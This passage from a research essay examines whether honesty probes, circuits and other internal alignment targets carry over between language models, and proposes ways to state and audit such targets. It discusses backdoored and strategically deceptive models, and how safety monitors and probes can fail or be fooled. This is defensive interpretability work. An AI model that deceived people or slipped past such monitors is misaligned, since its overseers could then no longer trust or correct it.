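No theorem settles whether the concepts that matter for alignment meet these conditions, so this is a matter of judgement. What a user wants from a conversation seems a good candidate, because the opening request and later corrections often both reveal it. General truthfulness is also plausible. One true statement is little evidence of how truthful a speaker is, but two batches of several hundred statements would usually give the same answer about whether the speaker mostly tells the truth, much like the two batches of coin flips. Truthfulness only has to be something that each batch reveals. Bob's latents have to explain everything the batches have in common, including dialect and subject, and they then determine any trait that both batches reveal.

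The honesty developers most want to verify is much less redundant. If a model lies only when nobody can catch it, any two batches of checkable statements will look like those of an honest model. Similarly, no number of prompts dated 2023 would show what the backdoored coding model does in 2024. The redundancy condition therefore tends to fail in the cases where observed behaviour doesn't show the difference, which are the main reason for wanting a mechanism-based target.

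Corrigibility seems an even worse candidate. It shows mainly when someone tries to correct an AI or shut it down, and most text contains no such attempt, so two passages chosen at random would rarely both reveal it.

The theorem concerns the concepts an agent uses to model its environment. If honesty is a natural latent, the theorem would give us reason to expect the next model to represent whether a speaker is honest, but it doesn't establish whether the model's own answers depend on that representation.

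### When predictions match exactly

A more specific result is available for the last layer of a language model. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's last activation for a text *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be the output vector of a token *y*. The model computes the probability that *y* comes next as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

where the sum covers every possible token *y*′. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem known as linear identifiability. Suppose that two such models have last activations with the same number of entries, *M*, and give exactly the same probabilities for every text. If their vectors are diverse enough, there is a single invertible matrix *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*) for every text, where *f*′ is the second model's last activation.

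The proof takes three steps:

1. Pick a reference token *y*₀. The denominators cancel when we compare two tokens, so log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).
2. The probabilities are equal, so this quantity is the same in both models for every token.
3. Pick *M* tokens for which no difference vector *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) is a combination of the others. This gives *M* linear equations for the *M* entries of *f*(*x*), and solving them gives *A*.

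For example, with *M* = 2, the difference vectors for two tokens might be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If the last activations for some text are (*a*, *b*) in the first model and (*c*, *d*) in the second, the equations are *a* = 2*c* and *b* = *c* + *d*, and this conversion is the same for every text.

The diversity condition requires the activations to span the whole space, and the difference vectors to do the same. Language models can meet it easily because they have far more tokens (about 50,000 in GPT-2) than entries in an activation. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped this condition and studied linear properties, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output probabilities have such a property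 or none do.

This is close to what a portable target needs, since every linear probe on the first model's last activation would have an exact equivalent in the second, even if their architectures differed. But two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The theorem also covers only the last layer, and most of the refusal, truth and persona directions researchers have studied come from earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe a similar result for those layers as an open problem. Two models could meet the theorem's conditions and still compute their last activations in completely different ways.

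### When predictions are only close

One might expect nearly equal probabilities to give nearly linear relations between representations. Whether they do depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL = average over *x* of Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*′(*y* | *x*))

where the sum covers every token *y*. Ordinary training on next-token prediction in effect minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations stay far from any linear relation.

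A small version of their construction has four tokens: "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck". In model A, the tokens' output vectors have length ρ and are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle, in that order. Each text has one clear next token, and the text's last activation has length 1 and points the same way as that token's output vector. Model B is the same except that the output vectors for "dog" and "car" are swapped, as are the activations of the texts that these tokens follow.

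No linear map converts model A's activations into model B's. In model A, texts that call for "cat" and texts that call for "car" have exactly opposite activations, and a linear map always sends opposites to opposites. In model B, the activations for these two groups of texts are at right angles.

The models nevertheless predict the same token for every text, with the same confidence. They disagree only about the unlikely tokens. When a text calls for "cat", model A considers "dog" more likely than "car", while model B considers "car" more likely than "dog". Lengthening the output vectors makes these tokens less likely, and the KL divergence gives them less weight:

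| Length ρ | Probability of the right token | KL divergence | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly, never rose above 0.001. As in the earlier four-cluster example, groups of inputs swap positions, which is compatible with models agreeing on close neighbours but disagreeing on global distances.

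They also found a milder case in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. One training run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, though it isn't an instance of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The classifiers' last activation had only two entries, so all ten classes had to fit in a plane and many had to have arbitrary neighbours. A language model's activations have many more dimensions. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

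### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Closeness is enough if the measure also takes account of unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance for this purpose. For each token *y*, let *s*(*y*) be the standard deviation across texts of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*), and let *s*′(*y*) be the same for the second model. One then measures how much

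log *p*(*y* | *x*) / *s*(*y*) − log *p*′(*y* | *x*) / *s*′(*y*)

varies across texts, again as a standard deviation. The distance is essentially the largest such value over nearly all tokens, or over a matching set of values with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. Two further terms, which have little weight in the experiments, compare the scales themselves.

If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of entries in the last activation. This bound excludes something only when it is below 1. For a model with 768 entries, that requires ε to be below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models, with two entries, would have needed a distance below 0.25 but were about 1.55 apart.

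Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a simpler measure. They shift each model's logits *u*(*x*) so that they average zero, and define

*d*² = average over *x* of ‖*u*(*x*) − *u*′(*x*)‖²

A small enough *d* guarantees that the mean canonical correlation is close to 1 and that a concept linearly readable from one model's last activation is approximately readable from the other's. In the four-token example, *d* is shown in the last column of the table and grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

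The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some floor τ. The limit is

*d*² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001, which is usually considered an excellent match, still permits a *d*² of more than 23,000.

This weakness has practical consequences for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to classify pictures of birds into 33 classes, with attributes such as crest colour also linearly readable from the last activation. They then trained students to match only the teachers' output for the classes, using three different measures of the mismatch:

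| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at the task but had lost almost all the linear structure a probe would need. If the attribute had been an honesty signal, an alignment target tied to it would have failed in a student that seemed like an excellent copy.

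The last activation had only ten entries here, and the attributes may still have been readable in earlier layers. Tsatsos's probes for unsafe requests still worked after distillation, but the students started from the same base models on which he had trained the probes. That starting point, rather than training to match outputs, could explain why the old representations remained.

Successful transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma show that separately trained models are often more alike than these guarantees require. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as how networks learn early in training, may explain this extra similarity. If so, a developer can't infer it from similar predictions and has to measure it for each pair of models.

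### Several correct explanations of one network

Even a perfect map between two models' activations would not settle whether they use the same mechanism, because researchers may be unable to determine which mechanism either one uses. Méloux and colleagues applied strict versions of the field's usual tests to the tiny XOR network with 85 working circuits. A circuit had to give the right answer on its own for every input. An interpretation of the circuit had to assign each neuron a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activity. To test a candidate algorithm, they took an intermediate value the network computed for one input, inserted it while the network processed another, made the same change in the algorithm, and checked that the network's and algorithm's outputs still agreed.

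These tests did not single out one explanation. XOR can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both", which uses the intermediate values "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second, so the two are incompatible descriptions of what happens inside the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. Of the networks they trained, fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm that passed the tests, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

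They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

The claim that two models share a mechanism is therefore ambiguous. Suppose algorithms 1 and 2 both pass every test in the old model, and algorithms 2 and 3 both pass every test in the new one. One auditor might describe the old model with algorithm 1 and the new one with algorithm 3, and report that the mechanism has changed. Another might use algorithm 2 for both and report that the mechanism has carried over. Both reports are consistent with the tests. The dispute over matrices and cosets in group networks was partly of this kind.

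More flexible tests make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. An auditor with a powerful enough map could therefore appear to find an honest algorithm in a dishonest model. Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, but that assumes models encode the relevant information linearly.

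#### Alternative sets of neurons in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for a similar problem in three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

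Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the model's preferred answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead for the right answer was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results.

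This is a milder problem than two incompatible algorithms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, like votes. When a motion passes by a narrow margin, several separate groups of voters could each have reversed the outcome, but it is still clear how the vote works. The finding still counts against targets that name particular neurons as the mechanism, even within one model.

### Stricter tests or a limited purpose

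One response is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest also requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out, and testing the explanation against several independent criteria.

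In one example from Yavuz's work, a stricter test changed the conclusion. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of the selected neurons also held on new questions. These results would meet the usual standards for treating the neurons as part of how the model recalls capitals. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so they were supplying a nearly constant signal that had little to do with any particular city.

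*Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In experiments that replace internal values, researchers assume, among other things, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the replacement doesn't activate a normally dormant one. A stated assumption may still be false, but a second auditor would know to check it in the next model.

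In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models' explanations without having to choose one. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence for two models, they make altered copies of each by disturbing components outside its circuit. They then measure how often a model's activations are closer to those of its own copy than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

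They first tested this on hand-built transformers that use six different methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. The score averaged 0.43 among the four methods that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. On the indirect-object task, the score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families.

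The hand-built networks are better evidence than GPT-2 and Pythia because their algorithms are known. The two language models also differ in their training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. The method still needs a circuit for each model to decide which components it can safely disturb, so it only partly avoids the problem of multiple circuits. But testing for equivalence is useful for portability, because an auditor who has studied one model could compare the next with it instead of explaining the next from scratch.

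The other response is to accept any explanation that serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model's behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a related view of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It accepts a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, under which many claims about what a network implements can be true, but argues that not every true claim is deeply explanatory. It also argues that little more can be required of an explanation when it covers a single, precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

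That standard is too low for most mechanism-based targets, because developers want to use them to predict behaviour on untested inputs and in models that don't exist yet. Two explanations of the backdoored coding model could make the same predictions for every prompt dated 2023 but different predictions for prompts dated 2024. An auditor can safely ignore the choice between explanations only if they make the same predictions for every case the target is meant to cover.

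## How to state an internal target so that it transfers

Similar behaviour does not guarantee a shared mechanism, so a developer who wants a portable target has to word it around whatever recurs in practice. That has differed a lot from case to case:

| Case | What changed | What recurred | What did not | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group operations | Seed | Scoring answers through representations of the group | Which representations and neurons the network used | Chughtai and colleagues |
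| Attention heads | Seed | Attention patterns in the early layers | Many heads in the middle layers | Bali and colleagues |
| Single neurons | Seed | About 5% of neurons in GPT-2 small | The other 95% | Nandan and colleagues |
| Dictionary features | Only the dictionary's own seed | 30% to 42% of features | The rest | Paulo and Belrose |
| Naming the right person | Further training, larger scale | The roles of the heads | The heads that filled those roles | Tigges and colleagues |
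| Truth | Post-training | The direction for simple facts | Good detection of sycophantic lies | Du and colleagues, Ying and colleagues |
| Safety monitors | Fine-tuning | The information that the probe needs | The direction that the probe reads | Duan |
| Whole representations | Scale, architecture | Which inputs are neighbours | How far apart inputs are | Gröger and colleagues |
| Copying a sequence | Architecture | The two-step method | The components and the position of the information | Wang and colleagues |
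| Refusal | Model family | A signal that predicts unsafe actions | Its strength and its effect on behaviour | Gupta and colleagues |
| Converted directions | Model family | Most of a probe's performance | Part of the steering effect | Sadeghi and Becker |

A new model family usually changes the seed, data and design at once, so the last two rows are the hardest tests.

Methods and roles recurred across models more reliably than their locations within the models. This is partly because a loose description fits more models than a precise one. The studies also measured similarity in different ways, so ranking the cases against one another makes little sense.

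There are at least seven ways to state an internal target, and they rely on universality to different degrees.

### By address

A target stated by address is a particular component, such as head 6 in layer 4, or a saved list of numbers. Reusing it assumes that the next model has the same parts in the same places. Even strong universality does not imply this, since two models could contain identical circuits in a different order.

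Applying such a target to a new model takes almost no work. The risk is reasonable for a compressed copy of the same model, because quantization rarely harmed Duan's frozen probes. Fine-tuning is riskier, and failures usually have no obvious sign. Average results can also understate the damage. Across all the updates, Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC. But at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

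### By role

A target stated by role refers to whichever component does a certain job, such as moving a name to the output, and researchers have to intervene on the component to confirm that it does that job. This assumes only weak universality, meaning that another model can use different components but has to divide up the work in a similar way.

The target fails if no distinct component performs the function it describes, as in the skull-drawing networks that learned each side of the picture separately. It can also fail if a component keeps its role but has the opposite effect on the answer, as copy-suppression heads do in GPT-2 and Pythia.

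Most of the effort goes into the search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. The auditor may also have to test heads in combination, because one can take over when another is disabled.

### By recipe

A recipe specifies a dataset, a procedure for extracting the signal, and an acceptance test that the signal must pass before the target applies. Using a recipe means assuming that the same contrast in the data will identify the same property in each model.

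A recipe for finding a probe can fail to transfer even if both models represent the property clearly. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out, many directions fit the training set when it has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 3,096 independent ways to change a probe's direction without changing its score on any training statement. The resulting probes can disagree about new statements. The recipe therefore has to specify both the data and the rule for choosing between these probes, such as the type and strength of regularisation.

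Fitting a probe takes little compute, but good training data are hard to produce. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains lie detectors for several models on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. No model wrote more than 3% of the transcripts used to train its own detector, and Qwen3.5-122B had the highest share. Using the same transcripts for every model makes comparisons cleaner, but a statement labelled as a knowing falsehood for the model that wrote it could be an honest mistake for another.

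### By transport from a reference model

Transport takes a target that researchers have already studied in one model and converts it for use in another. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early formal version of this idea. In that paper, an ontology is an agent's model of its environment, and a utility function assigns a value to each state in that model. If the agent adopts a better ontology, its old utility function may no longer be defined. For example, an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects.

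de Blanc's solution is to fit a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *t*. The value of the new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · *U*(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc also fits a map in the other direction and looks for the pair that lets each ontology best predict the other's observations and the results of actions. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see when it is at either end, but the middle squares look the same. It then learns there are five squares. In the best map from ten runs, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponds about equally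 to the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

If the goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The translation is clear for a goal the agent can recognise by observation, but ambiguous for one defined by an arbitrary position in the old ontology.

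This is essentially the rule that Sadeghi and Becker use to convert probes. de Blanc called his own method ad hoc and warned that it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Fitting a linear map to two language models' activations is much easier. The auditor needs both models and plenty of unlabelled text, and needs labelled examples only for the final test.

Transport assumes that the two models represent the property in corresponding ways and that a simple map can convert one representation into the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation only for natural latents, and even then the map could be complicated. A converted target can also carry over the old model's mistakes, or fail because the map is inaccurate on the relevant subjects.

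### By abstract algorithm

A target can also describe the steps of an algorithm without saying where in the model they happen. For example, an honesty target might require the model to estimate whether a claim is true and then use that estimate to decide whether to assert it. An auditor tests this by mapping the model's activations to the algorithm's variables and intervening on those activations.

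This assumes only that the algorithm recurs, but the target can become trivial to meet if the auditor allows complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task, and found maps under which every intervention gave the result their algorithm predicted. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score. An auditor should therefore limit the map's complexity in advance and run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

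*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that researchers dispute the usual restriction to linear maps, and that some small recurrent networks store sequences in clearly non-linear form. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way, so the restriction seems reasonable for now. The auditor still has to fit and test a map for each variable in every new model.

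### By departure from trusted behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require a description of the mechanism. The developer collects a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves well for normal reasons, and the target is for the model to produce its other outputs in the same way. For the backdoored coding model, the trusted set might contain prompts dated 2023. A successful detector would flag the 2024 prompts even if nobody had thought to look for a date signal.

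Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts the trusted examples and its own original answer to a new input. If the answer relies on the same mechanism as some of the trusted examples, these measurements should tend to rise and fall together. The method doesn't examine activations, because an attacker can sometimes make them look normal during harmful behaviour.

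This form needs almost no universality, since each model provides its own standard. But it assumes that the trusted set contains only good mechanisms. If a model flatters users throughout that set, the detector will treat flattery as normal. It may also flag a good response to an unfamiliar problem. Tests so far have mostly used backdoors that researchers planted, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked across all its models and tasks. The developer has to recheck the trusted set and rerun the detector for each new model.

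### By building the mechanism into a known place

A developer who controls training can choose where a mechanism forms. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) limits the updates from selected data to selected parts of the network. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask blocks updates to the other parts during the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights.

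Cloud and colleagues trained a language model of 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the learning signal from every entry of the activation except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a single number to that entry made the model write about California. The output vectors most aligned with the entry included those for "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had restricted the signal only for "California". They call this spread to related data absorption, and it is useful because a developer can rarely label every relevant example.

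Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version of the method to put biology knowledge into a dedicated part of a 254-million-parameter model and then delete that part. The method slowed learning on other subjects by about 6%. In separate models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the targeted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to an already trained mixture-of-experts model by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

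Another approach is to build labelled concepts into the model's design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with a concept module just before the output. The module uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts and accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Part of each prediction bypasses the labelled concepts, so an auditor who checks only those concepts could miss something.

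Building a mechanism in reduces the need for universality, because the developer puts it in the same place each time. Madsen and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in performance can be modest, but the developer has to control training and label enough data, and every later model has to go through the same process. The label could also be wrong. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, favours explicit concepts, but says we would still need criteria for whether a model encodes a concept or only something correlated with it. Shani also notes that researchers have mainly tested persistence across seeds for features found after training, not for those built in. Honesty would be harder to build in than knowledge of biology, because it isn't a subject that a classifier can easily pick out of the training data.

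### An honesty target written in two ways

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to assert only what it believes. In their experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ying and colleagues settled on a logistic-regression probe at layer 33, with activations averaged over tokens. A target by address might therefore be:

> At layer 33, the saved truth probe must give every factual claim the model makes a score above 0.

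This is precise but hardly portable, since Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers. It also says nothing about whether the truth signal affects what the model asserts. A recipe-based version could be:

> In ordinary conversations, the model's internal estimate of whether a claim is true governs whether it asserts the claim. The auditor finds this estimate with a fixed procedure and applies the target only if the result passes the acceptance test.

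The procedure might have five steps:

1. **Define a lie.** The developer could use von Klinski and colleagues' definition, which compares a statement with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Sincere mistakes then don't count.
2. **Collect examples from the new model.** The auditor finds questions that the model answers consistently, then collects honest and dishonest answers to them. Some of the lies should follow instructions, and others should come from user pressure or games that reward lying. The examples should be in chat format, because von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare statements can struggle in chats.
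3. **Remove shortcuts.** Some true answers should disobey the prompt, some should be longer than the false ones, and some should contain negations.
4. **Find the signal.** At several depths, the auditor computes both a regularised probe and the difference between the averages, since the best direction for detection may steer poorly. A separate set of examples determines the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues did something similar, reserving 50 examples from each of three datasets to choose their best overall probe and never using them for evaluation.
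5. **Set the threshold.** The auditor chooses it so that 1% of the model's own honest answers raise an alarm.

The developer should fix the acceptance test before anyone examines the new model. The pass marks below are only illustrative:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC of at least 0.95 for every kind of lie, not just on average |
| Threshold | At 1% false alarms, the probe catches at least half the lies of every kind |
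| Influence | Swapping the signal between honest and dishonest runs has at least half the effect of swapping the layer's whole activation |
| Random direction | A random direction with similar side effects has less than a tenth of the signal's effect |
| No claim | The probe scores about 0.5 on responses that assert nothing |
| Untrained model | The whole procedure fails on a copy with random weights |

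The first two checks are equivalent if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, but they can disagree for other distributions. The test needs both detection and influence because *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always succeed together. The "no claim" check follows a control by Jayabahu, whose probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the response contained nothing that could be a lie.

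#### When the test fails

A failure can mean several different things, and the auditor should respond accordingly.

If only the threshold check fails, the auditor can try resetting the threshold on fresh honest answers. If the probe does poorly overall, the auditor should first suspect the examples. Jayabahu recommends scoring one frozen direction across all the conditions and reporting its scores beside those of the refitted probes. The auditor can then try other layers or combining several directions. If the new model updates an old one, the auditor can also follow Duan's repair ladder, which starts with realigning the activations without labels and ends with retraining the probe.

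If none of this works, the developer should conclude that the target can't be assessed in this model. The developer loses one source of assurance, but the failure isn't evidence of dishonesty. The remaining options are to rely on behavioural tests, restrict how people use the model, or retrain it with the mechanism built in.

The most worrying result is that the probe detects lies reliably but the signal it reads has no influence on the model's answers. The auditor should check this using the difference between the average activations as well as the probe's own direction. If changing the activation along either direction doesn't affect the answers but swapping the whole activation does, something else at that layer probably determines what the model asserts. The model then fails the target, and the developer has to change the model, because retraining the probe would not help.

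If the procedure works on random weights, or the probe reacts to responses that contain no assertions, the procedure itself is flawed and the other results mean little.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing each version of the recipe. If the auditor tries ten versions and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Each revision therefore needs new test examples and, ideally, a stricter pass mark.

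The examples are the weakest part of this plan. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that none of the proposed workarounds seems sufficient alone. If a model passes the test, the target holds for the kinds of lies in the test, but the test might miss strategic deception if the model has learned it in situations nobody has managed to reproduce.

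### Why longer circuits travel worse

This honesty target has only two parts, an estimate of truth and its influence on the answer. A target that specifies a whole circuit is less likely to transfer, because every part has to recur in the other model. If each part recurs independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all parts recur is 0.81 for two parts and about 0.35 (0.9¹⁰) for ten.

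The assumption of independence is probably wrong for many circuits. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head to work, so the two are likely to appear together. If all ten parts were always present or absent together, the whole circuit would recur 90% of the time. At the other extreme, if each model lacked exactly one part, the whole circuit would never recur.

Accepting substitutes makes a target much more likely to transfer. Suppose each part has one substitute that also recurs with probability 0.9, again independently. At least one of the two is then present 99% of the time, and the chance of a complete circuit rises from 35% to about 90%. This is one advantage of naming roles instead of particular heads. A developer can also leave out any step that doesn't matter for the target.

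### How abstract should a target be?

The honesty target could take several forms, from the most specific to the most abstract:

1. The saved probe at layer 33 gives every claim a score above 0.
2. The truth signal found by the recipe governs what the model asserts.
3. Some internal representation of truth influences what the model asserts.
4. The model asserts only things that it would also say under neutral questioning.

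Each version is easier to apply to a new model than the one before, but the last describes only behaviour. The third still describes the model's internals, but it is too weak, because it would be satisfied by a model that usually tells the truth but overrides its own estimate whenever the user disagrees. The recipe can exclude that model if its test includes user pressure.

Abstraction therefore helps a target transfer partly because more models can meet an abstract target, including some that the developer wanted to exclude. If the maps are unrestricted, an abstract target can be even weaker than a behavioural one, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random models.

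A sensible rule is to choose the most abstract wording that still excludes the models the developer is worried about. The developer can describe a few such models, or train small examples of them, and check that each one fails to meet the target as worded. The target "no step makes the security of the code depend on the date" excludes the backdoored coding model, but "the model represents what secure code looks like" does not, because a model could use that knowledge to write insecure code.

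This rule covers only problems that someone has thought of. Anomaly detection can partly make up for that because it doesn't require the developer to describe the bad mechanism in advance. Combining anomaly detection with a recipe seems better than making either target more abstract.

### Does testing every model make universality unnecessary?

Duan concludes that auditors should, by default, recheck the monitors after any fine-tuning. One could object that if auditors have to do this for every model anyway, universality no longer matters, because each model would pass or fail on its own evidence whether or not others worked the same way.

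Universality can't replace the acceptance test, as the objection says. But the test only evaluates a candidate, and someone first has to know what to look for. Developersрџ choose the examples, layers, interventions and pass marks using experience with earlier models. If nothing carried over, each model would need a new research project, and few developers could finish one before every release.

Universality also affects how to interpret a failed search. Suppose a search finds a mechanism 90% of the time when it exists and never finds one that doesn't. If 95% of similar models have the mechanism, a failed search leaves only a 34% chance that the mechanism is absent, so the auditor should search again. If only half of them have it, the chance that it is absent is 91%, and the developer should probably accept that the target doesn't apply.

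Regularities between models can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Duan trained a predictor on information available before an update to estimate which probes would fail. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, it caught as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than the alternatives. It clearly beat simple averages on an unseen type of update, but only slightly on an unseen model. The experiment included just two models, so it is weak evidence of how well such predictions transfer in general.

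Moderate universality is therefore enough to be useful. The same recipe has to work often enough that auditors can start from it, even if they must always confirm the result.

### The gap to frontier models

Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and much of the best evidence about circuits comes from models with fewer than one billion. Some experiments used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and *Telling FIBS* includes Qwen3.5-122B. Outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons on the leading closed models of late 2026 because the developers don't publish the weights.

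Besides being larger, frontier models often reason at length before they answer and take many actions through tools, whereas most of the truth probes were trained on short statements. Even in *Telling FIBS*, only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. A signal that is clear at the end of a short statement like "The city of Paris is in France" may be harder to find, or may mean something different, halfway through a long plan.

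It is unclear whether recurrence becomes more or less common in frontier models. Larger models were more similar in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but attention heads were less stable in deeper models. Murphy and Brostow compared models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that the similarity of word directions across model families increased up to about one billion parameters, then levelled off. This gives no reason to expect similarity to collapse or keep rising in larger models.

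Researchers study the insides of frontier models. For example, the technique Murphy and Brostow used to compute word directions comes from work on Anthropic's Claude models. But that work examined each model by itself, and testing portability requires comparing at least two. Comparing seeds would mean paying to train a frontier model twice.

Developers have an easier option, because they already hold the weights of successive models and of smaller ones trained in similar ways. They could run one fixed honesty recipe on all of them and publish the results, including the failures. This would be better evidence about alignment targets in frontier models than any comparison between small open models.
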